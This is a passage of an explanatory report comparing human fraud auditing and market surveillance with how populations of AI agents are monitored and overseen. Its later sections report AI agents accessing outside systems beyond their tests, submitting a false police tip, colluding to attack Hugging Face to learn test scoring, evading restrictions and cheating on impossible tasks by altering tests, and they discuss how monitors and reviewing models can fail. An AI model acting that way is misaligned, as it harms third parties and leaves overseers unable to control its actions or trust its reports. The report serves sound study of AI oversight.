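Smaller frauds show a similar pattern. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about cases of people defrauding their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees supplied 55% of the tips. Internal audit, the next most common method, found only a little over a third as many frauds as tips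 did, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*.

External auditors found about 3% of the frauds in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024). They had found the same share in an edition about ten years earlier, when 7% came to light by accident, according to The American Genius. But most of the 2024 cases were never likely to concern an external auditor. Of those cases, 89% involved the theft or misuse of assets, with a median loss of $120,000, far below a large company's materiality threshold. Only 5% involved false financial statements. The survey also covers only frauds that somebody detected and an examiner investigated.

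### How Andersen's collapse revealed hidden fraud

If few frauds are exposed, fraud may be rare, or most of it may stay hidden. To find out which, researchers need a group of companies whose frauds nearly all come to light.

Andersen's collapse came close to creating one. The firm had audited about a fifth of large American public companies, and all of them suddenly had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had strong reasons to look hard for problems they might be blamed for, and journalists and short sellers were searching the same companies for the next Enron.

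Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Since it had begun before the extra scrutiny, the scrutiny could not have deterred it. If both groups had cheated equally often, and if everything at the former Andersen clients came to light, then:

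normal chance of detection = rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients

For example, their figures imply that about 14.4% of former Andersen clients had to correct more than clerical errors in their accounts, compared with 4.9% of other companies. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 34%. The researchers repeated this calculation for three other measures.

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated chance of detection in normal times |
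|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 59 | 52% |

The study's best estimate, which combines the first two rows, is that one-third of fraud comes to light (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). In an average year, shareholder lawsuits exposed securities fraud at about 3.4% of large companies. Dividing 3.4% by one-third gives the main result, that about 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud in any given year.

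Andersen's clients do not seem to have been more dishonest than other auditors' clients to begin with. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not clearly worse on any of them. The groups also showed no clear difference in 2004 to 2006, once the special scrutiny had faded. If some fraud at the former Andersen clients stayed hidden even under scrutiny, the true chance of detection is lower than one-third.

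The 10% estimate is less certain than the finding that much fraud stays hidden. It applies a detection rate from accounting misconduct to a broader class of securities fraud. Using the 47% detection rate measured for that broader class would give about 7%. However, the researchers consider 47% too high because new auditors had little chance of finding fraud outside the accounts. Almost all the cases also ended in settlements, so courts never established whether the companies had intended to deceive.

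### Should an audit find collusive fraud?

After Wirecard collapsed, EY said that even very thorough audit procedures might not uncover a fraud in which many parties collude. The international auditing standard on fraud supports this, since it says that collusion can make false evidence look convincing and that auditors are not trained to authenticate documents. An audit that treated every contract as a possible forgery would resemble a criminal investigation, and honest companies would have to pay for it too.

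The argument is sound when conspirators control every source an auditor could reasonably consult. It is a poor defence of the auditing at Wirecard, because getting confirmation directly from a bank is one of the most basic audit procedures. It also doesn't excuse Andersen's work on the Enron deals that the firm knew about and had helped to design.

Auditors also often fall short on ordinary work. The PCAOB found that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion on the accounts or on the company's controls. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The PCAOB chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits may be lower, and a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. But the limits of auditing don't excuse a firm that misses something because it skipped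 standard checks.

Auditors may find more fraud when others expect more of them. In Dyck and colleagues' earlier study, auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, when a new American standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The new standard may not explain the whole increase, because many companies were also changing auditors at the time.

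Stronger checks against collusion are practical if auditors concentrate them where a lie would have to be large. The materiality threshold usually rises with a company's size, so even a huge company may have only a few dozen bank balances large enough to hide a material fraud. The auditors can look up each bank's contact details themselves, write to its head office and refuse any reply that comes through the company or its trustee. These checks would have exposed Wirecard's missing cash years earlier, but not the conflicts of interest in Enron's partnerships, which Enron's board had approved.

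## How do regulators watch markets that trade faster than people can follow?

Regulators make firms record every order, use software to pick out suspicious trading, and have people investigate a small share of that trading afterwards. This process is too slow to stop a crash, so exchanges and brokers also use limits that block orders or halt trading without waiting for a person. Stock markets are the closest human precedent for overseeing AI agents at speed, because a few thousand people oversee hundreds of billions of events a day, most of them generated by machines.

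### A few thousand staff and 885 billion events a day

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that oversees about 3,200 American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. It also looks for misconduct across 35 stock and options exchanges. According to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), FINRA processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025. Most were orders, quotes, changes and cancellations, and only a small share were trades.

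FINRA had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, or one for every 239 million daily events. The SEC had about 4,200 in May 2025, down from roughly 5,000 a year earlier.

The next table combines event counts from FINRA's *Key Statistics* and the annual report with planned staff numbers from FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026).

| Year | Market events a day (billions) | Budgeted staff | Cases referred to other authorities |
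|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 337 | 3,736 | 1,651 |
| 2022 | 521 | 3,980 | 1,615 |
| 2023 | 546 | 4,200 | 1,935 |
| 2024 | 716 | 4,342 | 1,369 |
| 2025 | 885 | 4,382 | 1,729 |

From 2021 to 2025, events grew 2.6-fold while budgeted staff grew 17%, which gives a scaling exponent of about 0.16. FINRA's operating expenses, which include computing, rose 36%, for an exponent of about 0.3. Both exponents are far below those for bank supervisors and managers.

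These low exponents partly reflect what FINRA counts. A trading program that updates its quotes twice as often doubles the number of events without doubling the opportunities for fraud. Many of FINRA's staff also do other work, such as examining brokers' sales practices. The number of referrals hardly changed, which could mean that misconduct did not grow or that the same number of investigators could handle only the same number of cases.

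Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has around 5,000 staff, who supervise banks, insurers and lenders as well as markets. It receives reports of tens of millions of transactions a day, far fewer than FINRA, mainly because the reports cover only completed trades. The exchanges keep the full record of orders and hand it over on request. British exchanges and brokers must also look for suspicious orders and report them, so they do much of the first search for the regulator.

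### From an order to a penalty

In spoofing, a common form of manipulation, a trader who wants to buy a share cheaply places large sell orders that they intend to cancel. Other traders see the apparent selling pressure and lower their prices. The trader then buys at the lower price and cancels the sell orders.

To detect this, regulators need a complete record, because the cancelled orders matter as much as the trade. Software then searches the record for known patterns, such as large orders on one side of the market, a trade on the other side, and quick cancellations. It sends any matches to analysts as alerts.

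Most alerts are likely to be false, because honest trading is much more common than spoofing. Suppose traders produce 10 million sequences of orders a day, of which 1,000 are spoofing. A program that flags 95% of spoofing and 0.1% of honest trading will produce 950 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If trading grows tenfold, the number of alerts will too. A team of fixed size must then get better software, ignore more alerts, or set a higher threshold and miss more spoofing.

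Analysts dismiss an alert if they find an innocent explanation, such as a news story that gave the trader a reason to cancel the orders. Otherwise, investigators identify the trader and look for evidence of intent in emails, chat messages and repeated behaviour. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firms and brokers it oversees. The SEC can sue anyone who breaks securities law, but only criminal prosecutors can seek a prison sentence.

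In 2024, the SEC charged a Florida man, Zachary Stevenson, with making over $380,000 by spoofing thinly traded securities. He had sometimes used several brokers, or accounts in other people's names, so no single broker would have seen all his trades. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says SEC staff uncovered the case with a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail.

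### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail records every order for US-listed shares and options, from when a customer places it until it trades or is cancelled. One order may pass through several brokers and exchanges, each of which gives it a different reference number. The database links these numbers into a single history. It also gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow the same person's trading across brokers.

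The SEC ordered the exchanges to build the database in 2012, and they finished it in July 2024. Running it has cost much more than planned. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) compares a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year with a 2025 budget of $248 million, about 4.4 times as much. But the system also handled more than ten times as much data as planned, with 154 trillion events in 2024 against an expected 14.6 trillion a year. After cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

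Much of the political fight over the Consolidated Audit Trail has been about who pays for it and who controls it. The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the system and vote on its budget, while brokers have no vote. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding plan but left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court objected that exchanges could pass all their costs on to brokers while keeping control, as Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* explains. It also objected that the SEC had relied on outdated economic analysis.

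In March 2026 the SEC approved a new plan that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchanges, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The plan lets the system charge brokers only until March 2028. The American Securities Association, an industry group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities have challenged this plan too (SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026)).

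Opponents also object to the government holding a record of everyone's trades, which hackers might steal. In January 2026 the SEC ended the requirement to collect customers' names, addresses and birth years. Investigators can still see that one customer made a set of trades, but must ask a broker who the customer is. Better Markets complains that the SEC has also allowed the deletion of data older than three years, although the government generally has five years to bring a securities fraud case.

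On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking control of the database and paying for it with money from Congress (Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). FINRA, Citadel and the exchange companies Nasdaq and Cboe had supported funding by Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027. The change would make one body accountable for the cost but would expose the system to federal budget cuts.

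Under the proposal, brokers would have to keep most of their clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds. Fast trading programs react in well under one millisecond, so even complete brokers' records will not always show which of two orders came first.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC wanted the audit trail because of a crash that took regulators months to understand. At 2:32 pm New York time on 6 May 2010, when markets were already falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As prices fell, high-speed traders bought and sold the same contracts among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

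The steepest part of the fall took less than five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices then began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. Some traded for a penny and others for $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Nearly $1 trillion in market value had temporarily disappeared, according to Better Markets.

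The crash lasted about 36 minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their reconstruction on 30 September, 147 days later, a delay almost 6,000 times as long as the crash.

The report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities announced charges against him for spoofing the same futures contracts. They said he had used a program to keep large sell orders just above the market price, where they were unlikely to trade. At times on the day of the crash, these orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders on the exchange's books. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

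His share of the blame for the crash is much less clear than his guilt. The CFTC argued that he contributed significantly to the order imbalance that helped cause it. But he had switched off his program at about 2:40 pm, shortly before the steepest fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without causing a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, concluded that his orders were unlikely to have caused the crash and put more weight on the large sale and the nervous market.

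Missing data explains much of the delay in reconstructing what happened to shares, but not the delay in catching Sarao. The futures exchange had a record of all his orders and had questioned him about his cancellations. An outside trader who studied the market data later tipped off the authorities. The Consolidated Audit Trail would not have helped catch him, because it does not cover futures.

### Limits that act without a person

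The five-second pause in the futures market did what no investigator could have done in time. American stock markets now use several automatic controls:

| Control | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | All US stock trading normally stops for 15 minutes |
| Market closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% below the previous day's close | Trading stops for the rest of the day |
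| Price band | A large company's share price reaches a limit, usually 5% above or below its average over the past five minutes | Trades outside the band are impossible, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
| Pre-trade limit | An order is too large for the customer's credit limit or looks like a mistake | The broker's system blocks the order before it reaches an exchange |

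Market-wide halts existed before the flash crash, but the crash didn't trigger one because the threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell a little over 9%. Exchanges introduced the current price bands in 2013. Market-wide halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

Halting trading in some securities can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses. Traders struggled to value funds that held the paused shares, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. In theory, traders may also rush to sell before an expected halt, which makes the halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues analyse this effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024).

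Pre-trade limits act earlier and affect only one firm. The SEC adopted a rule in 2010 that makes brokers check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. What happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock traders, showed why such checks matter.

Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one. When the market opened, incoming orders activated old code on that server. The code kept sending orders to the market because it no longer recorded that earlier ones had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

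Knight's staff had received 97 automated emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old code there too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders, and Knight built up positions worth more than $6 billion. The SEC fined it $12 million in 2013, in the first case under the 2010 rule.

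A working limit would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand the fault. But a limit has to be tight and hard to dismiss. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader overrode a pop-up with 711 warnings, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

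### What surveillance misses

Alerts work best for patterns that somebody has already described. A program that searches for large orders cancelled within a second will miss a trader who waits two seconds or splits the orders among ten accounts. According to eflow, a company that sells surveillance software, FINRA has warned brokers about similar gaps in their own surveillance. Some review each day or customer separately, and so miss schemes that spread over several days or accounts.

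Software can also flag unusual trading without being given a description of the offence. This may reveal new schemes, but fast markets produce a lot of unusual trading that is legal, so analysts have more false alerts to dismiss.

Manipulation across markets is hard to detect because different regulators often hold different parts of the record. A trader might push down share prices to profit from a much larger bet in futures or options. In July 2025, India's securities regulator accused the American firm Jane Street of doing something similar with bank shares and options on a bank index, and ordered it to hand over about $570 million. Jane Street denied wrongdoing and appealed. The regulator oversaw both markets, but it began its inquiry only after the press reported on a New York lawsuit in which Jane Street accused former employees of taking a valuable strategy for trading in India.

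### Trading programs that learn to collude

Programs can learn to keep prices high, or to avoid competing hard, without any instruction to do so and without exchanging messages. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market, and measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

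profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If sellers would earn $100 under full competition and $150 by acting as one monopoly, a profit of $140 gives them 80% of the possible gain. The programs typically reached 70% to 90%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This response makes undercutting unprofitable, and human cartels keep prices high in the same way.

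Critics doubt that this would happen as easily in practice, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn in a market that hardly changed. But Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached high prices much faster. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

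*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied simulated traders who had private information about an asset's value. The traders could compete by trading heavily on that information, which would quickly move the price and shrink everyone's profits, or they could hold back and earn more.

The programs learned to hold back in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, they traded cautiously until a price movement suggested that another program had traded too heavily, and then traded heavily in response. When prices were noisy, they traded cautiously without this threat of retaliation, because a few unlucky losses led each program to abandon heavy trading and never properly test it again. Both behaviours raised the programs' profits and made prices less informative for everyone else.

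These results come from simulations, so they do not show how common such behaviour is in real stock markets. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. They had to infer which stations used the software from changes in the stations' pricing behaviour.

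Market surveillance is poorly suited to finding this kind of collusion because each order may look normal and investigators have no secret messages to find. American competition law prohibits agreements to fix prices but generally allows firms to respond independently to one another's prices. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed prohibiting pricing programs that punish rivals for competing. Investigators could test a firm's program by running it in a simulated market, cutting a rival's price and recording its response.

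## How are AI populations overseen now?

AI programs do nearly all the monitoring of AI agents, and people review the small share of activity that those programs flag. The company that runs the agents also does most of the oversight, and outsiders usually get access only when it invites them. Many of the published numbers come from OpenAI and from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Both companies released them after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

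### How many agents one person runs

Until recently, one person usually worked with one agent. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a shift to shared workspaces, where a team of people sets the strategy and Claude carries out the work.

Even a hobbyist can now run more agents than he can check closely. In *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, Corwin (2026) says he used to spend an hour a night trying to add one feature to a computer game. His agents now work around the clock on several computers and complete about eight changes a day, while he spends an hour a night playing the result. Even if only one agent is working at any moment, he does one hour of testing for every 24 hours of agent work. Playing the game shows him whether it works, but probably wouldn't reveal a security hole in the code.

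*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents, led by one of them, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. They took 28.7 hours, and no researcher steered them. In an earlier project with the same goal, a researcher had directed dozens of agents for 11 days.

The 1,000 agents wrote roughly two billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and produce), or about 1.5 billion words. At 250 words a minute, a person working full time would need more than 50 years to read them.

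Anthropic relied on automatic checks. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran. A second monitor reviewed every action separately, without holding up the work. Each agent also worked in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with no internet access.

Light supervision suited this project because a computer could check the finished proof, however many agents had written it. Most work can't be checked this way. A valid proof is also not evidence that the agents behaved well, since an agent that had tried to break out of its sandbox could still have contributed a correct step.

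### What AI monitors read

Anthropic also monitors the agents its own employees use. In its February 2026 risk report, it lists automatic monitoring of its coding agent, monitoring of proposed changes to shared code, security monitoring, and what employees happen to notice in their daily work.

Some checks act before harm occurs, like the limits that stop a broker's mistaken order from reaching the exchange. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that looks for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who can investigate after the agent has stopped.

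Other checks involve searching old records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. It found three incidents in which Claude models had accessed real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with the same fault. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for outside investigators, and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

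Anthropic then searched much more widely:

| Stage | Transcripts | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scan for signs of internet access | 481 million | 100% |
| Review by Claude | 9.2 million | 1.9% |

The wider search turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A random audit would have been a very inefficient way to find the four incidents, which took place over seven test runs. If each run produced one transcript, Anthropic would have had to draw about 167 million of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven. The automatic scan narrowed the 481 million to 9.2 million, which is still far too many for people to read. At ten minutes per transcript, reading them would take about 850 people a year.

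Claude reviewed only transcripts in which the scan had found signs of internet access, so the search could have missed misconduct that stayed inside a company's own systems. The reviewer can also make mistakes. When Anthropic tested a new type of monitor on three of the known incidents, the monitor missed the one that worried Anthropic most.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of how well they could exploit flaws in software. Each was supposed to work alone. Some had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

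About 1,200 of the agents contacted one another anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Of 533 agents already in contact with the others before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it.

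Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts. When they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and eventually supplied about 1,300.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only two million, three people reading ten hours a day for six days would have finished fewer than two of them.

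The investigators therefore had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing credits, worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing 20,000 agents would cost more than $6 million.

A random audit during the test could have been much cheaper, because so many agents were involved. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, about 75 randomly chosen transcripts would have given a 95% chance of including one of the 1,200 agents in contact, at a cost of about $23,000. Detecting the contact early would have cost far more. A few hours after the first message, only a little over 50 agents had joined in, and the same chance of finding one of them would have required about 1,800 transcripts.

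### How far the investigators could trust what they read

The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked parts of it by hand and found serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents' summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent under review. One summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively.

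Wijk and colleagues called their AI agents "often-unreliable". They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they were not confident they would have noticed if an agent had lied to them. But they also judged that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

About 7% of the transcripts used as evidence contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. The false entries the investigators found were all small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Financial auditors face the same difficulty when a company they audit can alter its own documents.

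To test whether their records were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. With 100 draws, an estimate of 95% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so OpenAI had probably not left out a large group of agents. The test could not detect conversations that were also missing from the collection of messages, and the investigators found signs that a small number were.

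### What critics objected to

Many critics complained that OpenAI had set the limits of the investigation. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been contacting one another without permission during training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It was also restricted to seven agreed questions, which left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

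The investigators also could not run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. Some critics concluded that the investigation does not count as independent, since METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged this pressure, and wrote that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their decisions during editing. They stood by their conclusions and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what they noted in the text.

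The other main objection was that the reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. If a model were inclined to cover for copies of itself, this method would fail when it mattered most. Critics asked whether the investigators could have used other companies' models as well.

These two objections call for different remedies. Some critics want a law that would let investigators choose their own questions and publish what they find, as American air accident investigators do. But those powers would not have helped three people read 1,300 transcripts. Models from several developers might have caught some of the errors, and more staff could have checked more of the analysis by hand.

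METR has since obtained better terms elsewhere. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over an initial eight weeks. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. But signing was voluntary, so another developer could refuse.

### A false police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

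Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious conduct. Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on their own web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

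The best-known case shows how long a record can go unread. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

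Anthropic had told its Claude model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that these instructions did not ban all form submissions. A technical block on all forms would have stopped the false homicide tip without requiring any judgement about which forms were harmful.

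On 28 September, Anthropic found in its own logs a false homicide tip that the model had sent to the Philadelphia police 72 days earlier, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay "unacceptable", although the tip had gone to spam and no detective had followed it up.

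Slow detection matters more as the number of agents grows:

violations before discovery = violations per day × days until discovery

If a group of agents repeats the same kind of mistake once a day and nobody notices for 72 days, it makes 72 mistakes. A group ten times as large makes 720 in the same time, so the overseer would have to notice within about a week to keep the number at 72. This applies to mistakes the overseer can stop after finding the first.

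After the discovery, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This fix had drawbacks, but it was dependable because an agent without internet access cannot submit online forms.

### Government overseers

Public bodies also test AI models. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

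Behaviour that occurs in nine runs out of 43, or 21%, takes few tests to find, since 13 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. It has since changed that practice, so the exercise exposed a weakness in the institute's own procedures as well as in the model.

Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but they included lawyers, policy specialists and administrators, and many worked on matters other than safety. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was smaller than the British institute.

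| Overseer | Staff | What it oversees |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Over 100 technical staff | Tests of advanced AI models |
| EU AI Office (2025) | Over 125 | AI Act rules for general-purpose models, and wider AI policy |
| IAEA safeguards department | 848 | Nuclear material in 190 states |
| FINRA | About 3,700 | About 3,200 brokerage firms |

Anthropic's largest search covered roughly two million transcripts for every employee of the British and European bodies combined, and Anthropic is just one of several AI developers.

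Their powers also differ. The British institute depends on developers to cooperate. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and, since August 2026, can fine them. In the United States, the White House now requires AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). But a company can report only what it has noticed, so such a rule would not have revealed the false police tip any sooner.

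Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in other industries to work out how large a public auditor of AI should be (*Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?*, 2024). They concluded that public capacity should be greater in industries that are riskier, larger and dominated by fewer companies. For a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union, that could mean hundreds of employees for auditing alone, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

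They also proposed dividing the work between public staff and private auditors. Public staff would carry out the safety tests that need access to a model's inner workings, because the information is sensitive and mistakes could be dangerous. Private auditors, under public supervision, could check a company's management and security, and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs.

The estimate is based on analogy, so it is a rough guide to scale. It also concerns audits of models and the companies that build them, and there are far fewer of these than agents. Several hundred people could plausibly examine the safeguards of a few large developers. But they would still depend almost entirely on the developers' records, and on AI systems to read them, to learn what individual agents had done.

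## Do the conditions that make human oversight work hold for AI populations?

In an online debate with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, a critic imagined ten thousand copies of a human mind, each thinking 50 times faster than everyone else. Shah replied that this was not very different from Sundar Pichai's position as chief executive of Google. He added that he would be much more optimistic if AI were only going to be that powerful.

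The critic thought that Anthropic's Claude models behave worse than people, and that an employee who acted like Claude would have been fired by now. Shah thought the critic was overestimating human employees, because candidates rehearse for interviews, staff mislead their managers, and senior people often flatter the boss. He agreed that AI models probably cheat on assignments more often, but suspected that people are more careful not to get caught. Companies already have imperfect remedies for such faults, and he expected those remedies to work much better on AI, because an operator can do things to a model that no employer can do to a person.

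The critic replied that the remedies are not good enough even for people, because non-profits often drift far from their original mission as they grow, and that faster workers would make the drift much worse. Shah accepted that organisations drift but did not see this as a massive risk. He also doubted that working 50 times faster matters much more than having 100 times the staff, as some companies and governments do.

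Shah's comparison between a faster worker and a larger staff holds for the amount of misconduct. If 1% of tasks go wrong, a worker 50 times as fast and a staff 50 times as large will produce the same number of bad tasks before the boss next checks. But a fast worker can also build on its own mistakes. An agent can do weeks of human work overnight, and an early error may affect everything that follows. With a larger staff working at normal speed, less work is built on each mistake by morning.

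The argument also depends on whether AI agents resemble employees in the ways that oversight relies on.

| Condition | What relies on it |
|---|---|
| People act largely independently of each other | Random audits and second opinions |
| Most people obey most rules unwatched | Small inspectorates |
| A penalty hurts whoever broke the rule | Deterrence |
| People protect themselves | Punishing violators in an announced order |
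| Some insiders talk | Uncovering collusion |

### Do copies act independently?

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, ran an experiment that shows how alike copies of a model can be. They gave 1,260 agents, running on seven models, short programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly because one of the five automatic tests contradicted the instructions, for example by treating 1900 as a leap year. An agent could report the contradiction, or cheat by changing the test or writing the expected answer into its code.

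Three agents running on the same model shared a chat with a fourth teammate, whose behaviour the researchers had scripted. It said nothing, admitted to cheating, or said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. This is the share of agents that cheated:

| Model | Silent teammate | Cheating teammate | Honest teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
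| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 98% | 45% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 90% | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 77% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

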